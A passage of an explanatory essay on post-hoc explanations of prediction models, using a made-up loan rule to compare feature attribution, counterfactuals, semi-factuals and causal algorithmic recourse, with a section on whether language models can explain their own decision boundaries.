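# Explaining a Model's Decision and Advising the Person It Affects: Two Purposes of Post-hoc Explanations

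## What a post-hoc explanation is and what it can be for

A prediction model is a rule that takes facts about a case and returns a prediction. Banks use such models to judge whether an applicant will repay a loan, and employers use them to sort job applications. The facts a model uses, such as income, debt and age, are its features. The output is often a score, which the organisation turns into a decision by setting a threshold. In machine learning, a program fits the rule to records of past cases instead of a person writing it by hand. The result can contain millions of adjustable numbers, too many for anyone to follow from input to output. Researchers call such a model a black box. The decision subject is the person the decision is about.

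A made-up lender with a very short rule will serve as an example. All sums are in thousands of dollars.

> Score = income − 0.5 × debt − 0.1 × loan − 2 × (years of age over 55)

The lender approves anyone who scores 20 or more. Applicant A is 65, earns 54, owes 40 and asks for a loan of 40. A's score is 54 − 20 − 4 − 20 = 10, so the lender refuses. Applicant B differs from A only in being 40 years old. B loses no points for age, scores 30 and gets the loan. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches, here every combination of the four features that scores exactly 20. A is ten points below the boundary and B is ten points above it.

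### Explanations after the fact

Anyone can read this lender's rule, so it hardly needs explaining, but a black box does. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished two approaches: transparency, which shows how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which offers other useful information about its output. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that someone produces afterwards, without changing the model. Lipton compared it with the way people explain their own choices, giving reasons that others find useful but that don't show how the brain works. Post-hoc explanations let an organisation keep a model that already performs well. The drawback, as *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) notes, is that the explanation may not reproduce the model's exact calculations.

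One common form is feature attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to one prediction. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near a single case and takes the scores from the simple model. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses game theory to calculate how the average output shifts when one more feature takes the person's actual value, and combines those shifts over all possible sets of the other features. A loses 20 points for debt, 20 for age and 4 for the size of the loan, but the attribution scores depend on whom A is compared with. Compared with B, A's whole shortfall of 20 points comes from age. Compared with a 40-year-old with no debt, the shortfall is 40 points, half from age and half from debt. Lenders often cut such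 a list down to the principal reasons, the few features that counted most against the person, which are called reason codes in credit scoring. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIME and SHAP explain a numerical score and not the decision that follows from it. A list of lost points does not show what change would turn a refusal into an approval.

A counterfactual is a changed input that would give a different decision, and in English it usually begins with "if" or "if only". Shmueli and colleagues trace the idea to Martens and Provost (2014), who explained why a model flagged a website as adult content by giving the set of words whose absence would have changed the label. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, applied the idea to decisions about people. In their example, a bank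 refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. Usually the change must also be small. In symbols, if the model *f* gives the output *y* for the person *x*, the counterfactual is the input *z* that minimises some distance between *x* and *z*, subject to *f*(*z*) ≠ *y*. There are usually several candidates. Applicant A would get the loan with 10 more income, or with 5 more income and 10 less debt, and which of these is "closest" depends on how one weighs income against debt.

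A semi-factual is an "even if" statement that describes a changed input leading to the same decision. Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, give the example of a bank that would still have refused a customer who had asked for slightly less. The preference for small changes is reversed for semi-factuals. Aryal and Keane's survey *"Even if" Explanations* (2023) observes that larger changes are more convincing, so "even if you trebled your income" is stronger than "even if you doubled it". Most methods therefore look for the largest change to a single feature that doesn't alter the decision.

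### Three aims for one counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues wrote about the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data-protection law, from the perspective of the person affected by a model's decision. They proposed that an explanation could have at least three aims: to help the person understand why the model made the decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show what they could change to get the desired result in future. They argued that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

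They also thought one counterfactual could serve all three. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan. The applicant then knows that income mattered. If the bank has the wrong figure on file, the applicant knows which record to dispute without checking what may be tens of thousands of items. If a pay rise is coming, the applicant can judge whether it is worth applying again. The example works because income affects the model's decision, a bank can easily get it wrong, and a person has some power to raise it. Many features meet only one or two of those conditions.

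Wachter and colleagues saw part of the difficulty. A person who raises their income by changing career also changes other things about themselves, so the counterfactual may fail as a guide. They replied that it would still show which facts had influenced the earlier decision. That is a fair point about understanding, but in making it they concede that a counterfactual can help a person understand a decision without being a reliable guide to changing it.

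Later writers emphasized this more. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that the aims are best treated separately. Applicant A is modeled on their example of a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan mainly because of age, and who could have had it either by being some years younger or by owing less and earning more. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, which is a person's ability to get a better decision through actions open to them. Someone who contests a past decision suspects that it was wrong and wants it changed, while someone who seeks recourse takes the model as given and wants to change a future decision. The features that support a complaint of discrimination, such as race, gender or age, tend to be ones people cannot change, whereas recourse requires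 features they can. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both purposes.

Huang and Grote's argument is convincing for complaints about discrimination but less so for complaints about a wrong figure, because a person's income may be both recorded incorrectly and something the person can change. However, they consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find such errors.

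### Understanding and action

Two purposes follow from these aims. An explanation for understanding is meant to show how the model reaches its decisions, while an explanation for action is meant to help a person choose what to do. Contesting a decision falls between the two because it is an action, but it relies on evidence about how the model decided.

This difference resembles the one between functional and structural understanding, which Sokol and Flach (2021) discuss in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*. Someone with a functional understanding of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb, while someone with a structural understanding knows about the circuit and the current and can apply that knowledge to other circuits. Good advice about a loan requires only a functional understanding, and only of the one factor the applicant can change.

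Developers mostly want to understand the model. They look for errors in the data, features the model should not rely on, and behaviour that makes no sense, such as a better chance of approval for people who earn less. Auditors and regulators also want to understand the model, and according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), they may ask for explanations that demonstrate compliance with legal and ethical standards. Decision subjects are the group with an obvious interest in what they can do about a decision, but they also want to understand it. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for a common framework for explanation methods, describes the affected user as someone who may ask either why an outcome occurred or what could change it.

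In practice, engineers and data scientists were the main users of explanations of single predictions, according to interviews reported in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). They used these explanations to check models before release. Organisations seldom shared the explanations with the people affected. In 2024, *Information That Matters* still described the needs of decision subjects as something research had not explored in depth.

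An explanation must also meet different requirements for each purpose. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou, 2025) compares a bank customer who wants guidance with an engineer who wants to know how the system behaves. Both need plausibility, meaning that the changed input should resemble cases that occur in the data, which rules out a customer aged minus one. Only the customer needs every change to be actionable, meaning that it involves features a person can change directly. Under the same restriction, the engineer would never discover a bias tied to gender or ethnicity, because no counterfactual could vary those features.

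### Four statements about one loan

The made-up lender's rule makes it possible to check four statements, two of each form, and to ask what each is good for.

| Statement | Changed input | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| If only A were five years younger | Age 60 | 54 − 20 − 4 − 10 = 20 | Approval |
| If only A owed 20 less | Debt 20 | 54 − 10 − 4 − 20 = 20 | Approval |
| Even if A asked for a quarter of the loan | Loan 10 | 54 − 20 − 1 − 20 = 13 | Refusal |
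| Even if B asked for three times the loan | Loan 120 | 54 − 20 − 12 − 0 = 22 | Approval |

A learns from the statement about age that the lender counts age heavily enough to change the decision even if A's finances stay the same. A does not learn that the penalty starts at 55 or that it is two points a year. The statement is useless as advice because age is an immutable feature, one that cannot change in the direction A needs. If A waits until 66, the score will drop to 8. But A may be able to use the statement in a complaint if the rules that bind the lender forbid it to hold age against an applicant.

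The statement about debt gives A a target. A person can in principle pay off 20, although *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) warns that a change that is easy for one person may be hard for another, and may conflict with plans the model has no data on. Also, if A needs a year to pay, being a year older lowers the score by two more points and raises the target from 20 to 24. The statement is true but one-sided as an account of the decision. B owes exactly as much as A and got the loan, and an applicant who heard only about debt would have no reason to suspect that age mattered. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh say the debt statement in their own example is not meant to provide understanding, because it hides the feature that weighed most. They also cite an earlier argument by Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) that such statements are recommendations, not explanations.

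From the statement about the smaller loan, A learns that the size of the request is not the obstacle, since even a request for almost nothing would score just under 14. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, discuss a similar applicant, who is refused a loan of $70,000 and told that a request for $10,000 would also have failed. They suggest that such a statement prompts the applicant to look for some other factor, perhaps a poor credit rating, but it does not identify that factor. Loan size can still matter to this lender, because B would be refused a loan of 160. The statement has a small practical value for A, who now knows that asking for less would not help. Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, doubt that semi-factuals about refusals are useful, and worry that they make the person's situation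 seem hopeless.

Kenny and Huang prefer to start from a favourable decision, as in the statement about B. B can borrow up to three times as much, perhaps for a larger house, and still be approved. They call the person's benefit from such a change the gain. The true limit is a loan of 140, at which B would score exactly 20. B cannot tell from the lender's score whether to take on that much debt. B learns that loan size has little weight in the model at this distance from the boundary, but learns nothing else about the model, including how it uses age.

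These inferences are easy to check because the rule is a simple sum. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, studied how far they extend to harder cases. They take all the models that someone considers possible and that agree with the prediction for one person, then keep only those that would also yield the same explanation. The explanation counts as informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original, by a standard measure from learning theory. For simple sums like the lender's, earlier results guarantee that SHAP recovers the model's coefficients. For complex models, Günther and colleagues proved that the common methods are not informative. Counterfactuals are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, but informative when there is a known limit on how fast the output can change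 as the inputs change.

This result is a bigger problem for understanding a model than for acting on its decisions. Whoever produces a counterfactual can check it by running the changed input through the model, however complicated the model is. A can therefore rely on the statement about debt for an application with exactly those figures, submitted while the same model is in use. If the model is a black box, though, A cannot assume that an application with slightly different figures would get the same decision.

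## Counterfactuals used to find out how a model decides

Someone who wants to understand a model can experiment on it by changing the input, running the model again and checking whether the decision changes. The possible changes are far too numerous to try them all, so most methods search for the closest counterfactual, which is the input most similar to the original that gets a different decision.

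### The search and the measure of distance

Wachter and colleagues wrote this search as a formula that a program can work through:

> Find the x′ that minimises λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, x′ is the changed input, f(x′) is the score the model gives it, and y′ is the score the person would need, which is 20 for applicant A. The first term grows as the score gets further from y′. The second term, d, is the distance between the changed input and the real one. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. The program starts from a random x′, adjusts it in small steps that lower the total, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. This kind of search can get stuck on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points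 and kept the best result.

The formula does not specify d. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation and adding up the results. The median absolute deviation measures how much people differ on a feature, and is the median distance between their values and the feature's median value. Dividing by it makes a change count for less when the feature varies widely. Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones also tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features.

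Applicant A's case shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the median absolute deviation among the lender's applicants is 8 years for age, 15 for income and 40 for debt. Each change in the table would bring A's score to exactly 20.

| Change | As a percentage of A's own value | Divided by the median absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years younger | 8% | 0.63 |
| 10 more income | 19% | 0.67 |
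| 20 less debt | 50% | 0.50 |

The program could give four different explanations of A's refusal, all correct statements about the same rule. In percentage terms, the change in age is by far the smallest, so the program would report that A was refused for being five years too old. With the other measure, it would report the debt, or the income if incomes varied more, with a deviation of 25. Squaring the percentage changes before adding them would spread the change over everything: about 4.2 years younger, 1.4 more income, 0.4 less debt and a very slightly smaller loan.

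Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. For a student with a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a poor prediction, the program proposed raising the grade average to an impossible 8.4 when it used plain squared differences. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an impossible change in grades counted as small. With the distance based on median absolute deviations, the program left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

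### Changing what a person cannot change

A distance measure can also rule out certain changes, for instance by assigning an infinite distance to any change of age. This makes sense for advising a person, but it would hide some of the most important things a model can do from someone trying to understand it.

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues distinguish a third use of counterfactuals, vulnerability assessment, from user guidance and system understanding. In vulnerability assessment, an engineer looks for inputs that break the system, and the changes need not be plausible or actionable. For understanding a system, they recommend looking at many counterfactuals, because the contrast between two can reveal more than either alone. In their example, an applicant would get the loan with $10,000 more income, or with $1,000 more income and a change of gender. The lower income requirement for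 the other gender points to a possible bias.

The same comparison works for A, who would get the loan with 10 more income, or with 2 more income if A were four years younger. Being four years younger therefore has the same effect as 8 more income, so each year is equivalent to 2 in income, which is the true rate in the lender's rule.

Counterfactuals revealed bias in the law-school network. For the two Black students among the five that Wachter and colleagues show, the closest counterfactual changed the student's race to white and raised the exam score. For the three white students, it changed only the exam score. A counterfactual that has to change race is evidence that the prediction depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that the network ignores it. An auditor who saw only the white students' counterfactuals might have concluded that race played no part, even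 though the same network produced all five predictions.

In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) trained a model on records of US bail applicants to predict who would reoffend within two years. The model predicted that one African-American woman over 45, charged with a felony and with ten prior offences, would reoffend. Changing only her race, to Caucasian, reversed the prediction.

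A case like this is a good reason to investigate, but it concerns only one person. Wachter and colleagues thought that large-scale statistical analysis was probably better for finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions. They also noted that showing that a protected feature affected a decision does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because its use may be justified.

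### Impossible inputs

Researchers disagree over how realistic the changed input has to be. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues want realistic changes when the goal is to understand the system, because they think nonsensical ones would make meaningful biases hard to find among the noise. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that impossible changes are acceptable, and perhaps necessary, if the developers trained the model so that it can respond to them. They add that if the developers blocked unrealistic inputs, the explanation method should block them too.

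Sullivan and Kasirzadeh disagree with Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues only over inputs that nobody could have. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's main example is an applicant who would have got the loan if younger. The applicant cannot become younger, but a 60-year-old with the same finances is an ordinary applicant, so Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues would accept that counterfactual too.

The made-up lender's rule accepts such inputs. If A asked for a loan of −60, the score would be 54 − 20 + 6 − 20 = 20, and the lender would approve it. This result also tells us something about ordinary loans, because the rule is a simple sum in which each unit of loan always lowers the score by 0.1 points. We can't safely make the same inference for a black box. Its training data contained no negative loans, so its output for one may be unrelated to how it scores real applicants. Requiring realistic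 cases therefore seems right for anyone asking how a lender treats its applicants. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's position makes more sense for a developer who wants to know everything that training has put into the model, including behaviour that no applicant will ever trigger.

A security engineer, however, would find the negative loan useful, because A can get approved by typing a minus sign if the lender's online form accepts one. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues give empty fields and invalid values as examples of what such an engineer might try.

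Wachter and colleagues also count adversarial examples as counterfactuals of this kind. An adversarial example is an input, often an image, with changes so slight that a person can barely see them, but which the model classifies differently. They point out that DeepFool, a well-known method for making adversarial examples, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its label, which matches the definition of a counterfactual. In practice, though, adversarial methods usually make tiny changes to many pixels instead of a clear change to a few features, and the altered images seem to fall just outside the range of realistic ones. An engineer who finds one learns that the model is fragile, but probably not much about what the model looks for in a normal picture. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought that researchers needed better ways to describe what counts as a realistic image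 before counterfactuals could reliably explain image models.

The choice of distance measure matters for robustness tests too. Some attacks change a single pixel, and others change every pixel slightly. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues therefore recommend testing with several distance measures, since each can expose a different weakness.

### What one counterfactual leaves out

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh note that a complex model may have thousands of counterfactuals for a single decision, even among realistic inputs. Some give conflicting reasons. A's age counterfactual leaves the debt unchanged and suggests that age was the problem, while the debt counterfactual suggests that the debt was. Someone has to choose which to report, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh worry that an organisation will choose the one that suits it. They call this explanation hacking.

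A counterfactual also doesn't rank the features. A loses 20 points each for debt and age, yet the percentage change in age is less than a sixth of that in debt. The size of the change depends on the units and A's starting point as well as on the model. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think closeness to the decision boundary is a reasonable guide to the core reasons for a decision, but they concede that there is no objective way to measure it. They also suggest pooling many people's counterfactuals and looking for features that recur. That would do more to explain the model as a whole than to explain why it refused A.

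Feature attribution ranks the features but loses some accuracy. Mothilal and colleagues object that LIME's simpler model is not guaranteed to agree with the real one. A counterfactual comes directly from the real model, so it is exactly right, but only about one point.

Several counterfactuals together might give a better picture of the decision boundary, and Mothilal and colleagues tested this in an early and influential study. Their program, DiCE, looks for a whole set of counterfactuals at once. It minimises the formula

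> average miss + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × diversity

The first two terms serve the same purpose as in Wachter and colleagues' formula. The third favors counterfactuals that differ from each other. For two counterfactuals at distance s, the diversity is 1 − 1/(1 + s)², which is zero if they are identical and approaches 1 as s grows. For larger sets, the program uses the determinant of a matrix built from the distances between all pairs.

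Mothilal and colleagues measured how much such a set of counterfactuals conveys by using a very simple program as a stand-in for a person. The program has only the original case and its counterfactuals, and it gives any new case the label of the nearest of these. They generated 1,000 random cases at each of three distances around each original and compared the program's labels with the model's output. They scored the program by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the program finds most of the cases with the other outcome and raises few false alarms.

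On census data, where the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, four counterfactuals gave an F1 of 0.44 for cases close to the original. LIME's simplified model scored 0.19, although it drew on 5,000 sampled cases. Counterfactuals also did better in most other comparisons, but on data from the lender LendingClub, ten counterfactuals did worse than LIME near the original because the stand-in missed too many approvals. Surprisingly, the sets DiCE produced without the diversity term scored about as well on every dataset except LendingClub's. Most of the improvement came from the first two counterfactuals.

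This is decent evidence that a few counterfactuals carry more information about the nearby boundary than LIME's scores do, though an F1 of 0.44 is still low. The test may underrate what a person could learn from a minimal counterfactual. Given A's debt of 40 and the counterfactual debt of 20, the stand-in would place the switch halfway between them, at 30, whereas a person who heard "if only you owed 20 less" would correctly place it at 20. No people took part, so the test cannot show whether they would actually learn this.

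### Statements about the model and statements about the world

In the census data, some of DiCE's counterfactuals changed a person's predicted income to over $50,000 partly by switching their marital status to married. Mothilal and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between marriage and higher income in the data. These counterfactuals correctly describe what the model would predict, but they are not evidence that getting married raises a person's income.

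Shmueli and colleagues explain this by comparing two fields that use the word "counterfactual" differently. In causal inference, researchers choose a change in advance and estimate its effect in the world. They might ask whether race affects a person's chance of getting a job interview. When explaining a model, a program starts with an outcome and searches for a change that produces it. A rejected applicant might learn that the model would have predicted an invitation if the résumé had mentioned Python and AI. This kind of explanation concerns associations the model learned from its training data rather than causes.

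The two kinds of claim also need different evidence. Anyone with access to a model can test a claim about its output by running it on the changed input. Researchers in causal inference usually compare averages across groups and rely on assumptions they cannot fully test, because nobody can observe the same person's life both with and without a job or a medical treatment.

A counterfactual can help explain how a model decides even if it reflects only a correlation. If a lender's model favours married applicants, the lender should know this whether or not marriage makes people more likely to repay. Wachter and colleagues likewise left causal relationships between features out of their method. But a counterfactual can mislead someone who reads it as a claim about the world. "If A were 60, the lender would approve the loan" is true, but it does not show whether 60-year-olds repay more often than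 65-year-olds.

### Language models on their own decisions

All these methods use a separate program to query the model. With a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, a user can also simply ask the model what would have changed its decision. The answer usually sounds sensible, but it may not be correct.

The most thorough test is in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns et al., 2025). Mayne and colleagues built three datasets small enough to list every possible input. In one, a language model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, given one of 1,920 combinations of age and education. The other two concerned house prices and heart disease. They ran seven models on every input to find each model's exact decision boundary. They then asked each model for a counterfactual to each of its predictions and checked the answer in a new conversation,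 where the model could not see its earlier prediction.

When models were asked only for a counterfactual, their answers nearly always changed the prediction but altered the input much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 changed the prediction every time on all three datasets. On average, it overshot the closest valid counterfactual by 16% of the full range of the data for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it gave the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, which reveals almost nothing about where the model's decision boundary lies.

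When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest possible change, the models often suggested changes too small to alter the prediction. On the income data, the share of counterfactuals that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%, averaged over the seven models. A person who followed one of these suggestions would usually have got the same decision again. Across all the datasets, the models found an exact closest counterfactual 14.9% of the time, up from 2.9% without the instruction, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

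Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple causes. Erratic predictions were not the only cause, because 91% of one model's failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle either, because o3 always picked the closest of four cases correctly when asked to. In 30 samples of another model's written reasoning, they found no attempt to predict its own answer, and the text often referred to the classifier as if it were a different system. Explicitly instructing the model to predict its own behaviour raised the success rate only from 21% to 23%.

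Models have improved a great deal since then, and Mayne and colleagues' result may not hold for the best current ones. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to edit texts just enough to change their own classifications. The models judged whether a film review was positive and, in a second task, whether one statement followed from another. Larger models did much better, which gives some reason for optimism. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model changed its own prediction 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Over all the tests, each doubling of size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points.

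Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The tasks probably explain the difference. A film review contains obvious words to swap, such as "dull" for "engaging", whereas the boundary in the income data lies at a particular age and level of education. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how similar the edited text was to the original, but did not test whether a smaller edit would have worked. When they asked the model which words had caused its prediction before editing the text, the edits were usually smaller and closer to what human annotators considered relevant, but they did not reliably change the prediction more often. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the success rate fell from 94% to 83%.

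Other researchers have asked whether models know anything about themselves that an outsider could not work out. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on new kinds of prompt, and became about as accurate as a strong outside model that read the same conversation. But a second model learned to predict the first one's behaviour just as well from the same training data, which suggests that the first had no inside knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, similarly found that models predicted their own behaviour no better than that of capable AI agents in general, and that this was true even of the most advanced models.

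However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour better than explanations from outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) also reports a form of inside knowledge, in that a trained model could describe its own behaviour better than the answers it had learned from did. The question is still open, and these studies mostly test predictions and explanations in general, not the smallest change that would reverse a decision.

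A lender that uses a language model can test any proposed counterfactual immediately by submitting the changed application in a new conversation. Confirming that no smaller change would have changed the decision is much harder. Mayne and colleagues could do it only because their datasets had two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible inputs. Real loan applications have far more features, and far more combinations of values are possible.

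## Counterfactuals used to advise a person: recourse

By some measures, applicant A's closest counterfactual is one in which A is five years younger. That information is useful to an auditor but not to A. To advise A, a program has to search among the changes A could make and rank them by how hard they would be for A.

### From distance to cost

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, wrote the search like this:

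> Find the action a that minimises cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the person's current data and a is a list of changes, one for each feature. The action set A(x) contains every combination of changes open to someone with data x. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and can only have a whole number of credit cards. For an immutable feature, the only permitted change is zero.

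Ustun and colleagues solved this problem for linear models, which add up weighted features much as the made-up lender does. They divided each feature's possible changes into a grid and passed the problem to standard optimisation software, which either finds the easiest action or proves none exists. In their experiments, the software took less than a tenth of a second per person.

The cost function has to represent effort, and ordinary distance does this badly. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, gives the example of two people whom a bank advises to earn $700 more a month. One earns $8,000 and the other $1,200. The distance is the same for both, but the second person has a much harder task. Ustun and colleagues therefore measured changes in percentiles of the population that the model will judge. They proposed two versions:

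- The maximum percentile shift counts only the largest shift in any one feature. If the cheapest action costs 0.25, the person cannot get approval without moving some feature by at least 25 percentiles.
- The total log-percentile shift adds up the changes and charges more for those that start from a high position. Going from the 90th percentile to the 95th halves the share of people ahead, while going from the 50th to the 55th reduces it only from 50% to 45%. By this measure the first move costs more than six times as much.

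The maximum shift is more useful for auditing a model than for advising a person. Suppose that A could secure the loan either by earning 10 more, a shift of 17 percentiles, or by owing 20 less, a shift of 13. Doing half of each would also secure the loan, and the maximum shift would be only 8 or 9 percentiles because the smaller of the two shifts isn't counted. Yet A may well find two modest changes harder than one larger one. Ustun and colleagues used the total shift for advice.

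They also gave people a list of actions to choose from, called a flipset. The program finds the easiest action, rules out changing that same combination of features, and searches again. A's list would include earning 10 more, owing 20 less, and a mixture of the two. It would not include a smaller loan on its own, because that could never raise A's score above 14.

Beretta objects that percentile costs are symmetric, so getting worse costs as much as getting better. This matters because advice occasionally asks people to get worse. One of Ustun and colleagues' own flipsets, for a 28-year-old, includes an increase from zero to one in the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late. Such a change is terrible advice, even if it is possible, low-cost and effective. The model presumably picked up a quirk of its training data, and nothing in the action set ruled the change out.

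### When no action exists

Suppose A were 80 with the same finances. Age would then subtract 50 points, leaving a score of −20. Paying off all the debt and asking for almost no money would raise it to just under 4. The remaining points would have to come from income, and if A were retired and could not earn another 16, no action in the set would lead to approval.

Ustun and colleagues treat this result as proof that the person has no recourse under the model. The lender will refuse this applicant for as long as it uses the model, whatever the applicant does. An ordinary search for the closest counterfactual can't establish this, because it may return an impossible change, such as a lower age, or miss a possible one.

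The certificate depends on the limits in the action set. If the lender assumes that nobody can raise their income by more than 5%, the program will wrongly report that many people have no recourse. If the lender sets no limit, the program will report that almost everyone has recourse, including people who would have to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million. Ustun and colleagues prefer loose limits, because an audit will show that such changes are very difficult. The certificate is available only for linear models. For other models, a program can approximate the decision boundary near the person with a straight line and may find a useful action, but if it finds none, the person may still have recourse.

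Audits of this kind can reveal problems that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ustun and colleagues trained several models to predict credit card defaults from the records of 30,000 people, varying a setting that pushes a model to use fewer features. Raising the setting hardly affected the error rate, but it left some people with no recourse and increased the median difficulty score of recourse for the rest from 0.20 to 0.39. Those without recourse were held back by a feature they couldn't change, which recorded whether they had ever defaulted on a loan. A lender could replace it with a feature recording whether they had defaulted recently, which would change if they waited.

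A second experiment left people under 35 out of the training data, to imitate the shortage of credit records for young adults. The median young adult whom this model refused had to shift some feature by at least 66 percentiles to get approval. With a model trained on everyone, the figure was 14.

### A target and a way of reaching it

Ustun and colleagues' formula adds the changes to the person's data and leaves every other feature unchanged, but in real life changing one feature often changes others.

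Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish contrastive explanations from consequential recommendations. They imagine a software engineer whom a bank has refused a mortgage. If she asks why, the bank can give her a contrastive explanation, which describes a profile that would have got the loan. If she asks what she can do, she needs a consequential recommendation, which is a set of actions that would give her such a profile. Beretta illustrates the difference with a student who fails a calculus exam after getting five of ten multiple-choice questions right. The student would have passed by choosing A for question 3 and B for question 6, but knowing this is no help with next week's exam, whereas advice to revise derivatives and integrals would be.

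For a recommendation, the search becomes:

> Find the action a in A(x) that minimises cost(a; x), subject to f(x′) = approval, where x′ is the person's data after a has taken effect

Calculating x′ requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) illustrate the difference this makes, using an applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000, and this applicant is $25,000 short. In their example, people save 30% of their salary, so the balance equals 0.3 × salary plus an amount that varies by person.

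The program first calculates that personal amount. A salary of $75,000 accounts for $22,500 of the balance, which leaves $2,500. The program then changes the salary to, say, $85,000 and recalculates the balance as $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

| | Salary | Balance | Salary + 5 × balance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 | Refusal |
| Nearest counterfactual | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 | Approval |
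| Pay rise, ignoring its effect on savings | $85,000 | $25,000 | $210,000 | Refusal |
| Pay rise, including its effect on savings | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 | Approval |

A method that treats the features as independent would recommend saving another $5,000. It would treat the $10,000 pay rise as too small and require one of $25,000. With the causal model, the $10,000 rise is enough, and Karimi and colleagues calculate that it takes about half as much effort as the extra saving.

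The action that requires the smallest direct change does not lead to the nearest counterfactual. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the feature's range in the data, and their relative weights imply that salaries range about four times as widely as balances, so $10,000 of salary counts the same as $2,500 of savings. The pay rise moves the person 2,500 units and the additional savings that result move them another 3,000. The total of 5,500 units is further than the 5,000 units to the nearest counterfactual, but the program counts only the 2,500 that the person changes directly.

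The $3,000 of savings is not free, since the applicant has to go without spending that money and may need a year to put it aside. Whether a 13% pay rise is easier to get than $5,000 of savings depends on the person and the job market. The example is still useful because it shows that a method can reject an action that would work if it ignores the action's effects.

Ignoring the effects can also make a method recommend an action that fails. Suppose A follows the advice to owe 20 less, and does so by selling a garage that brings in 4 a year in rent. Income falls to 50 and the score is 50 − 10 − 4 − 20 = 16, so the lender refuses again. A would have to pay off 28 to make up for the lost rent. Karimi and colleagues proved that, in general, changing only the features listed in the nearest counterfactual is guaranteed to produce that counterfactual only if those features don't affect the others.

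A causal model can also account for features that people can change only indirectly. Nobody can set their own credit score, but regular repayments may raise it. A program can therefore forbid direct changes to the credit score while counting any improvement that follows from other actions.

Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on a German credit dataset. A model had classed a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. The nearest counterfactual made him six years older. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By its estimate, this would take 42% less effort than following the nearest counterfactual. Across 50 such people, the actions taken from nearest counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones with one type of predictive model,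 and 65% more with another. Karimi and colleagues calculated these differences rather than observing them. They estimated the causal equations by fitting straight lines to the data, then used the same equations to work out what each action would achieve.

### What a particular person can do

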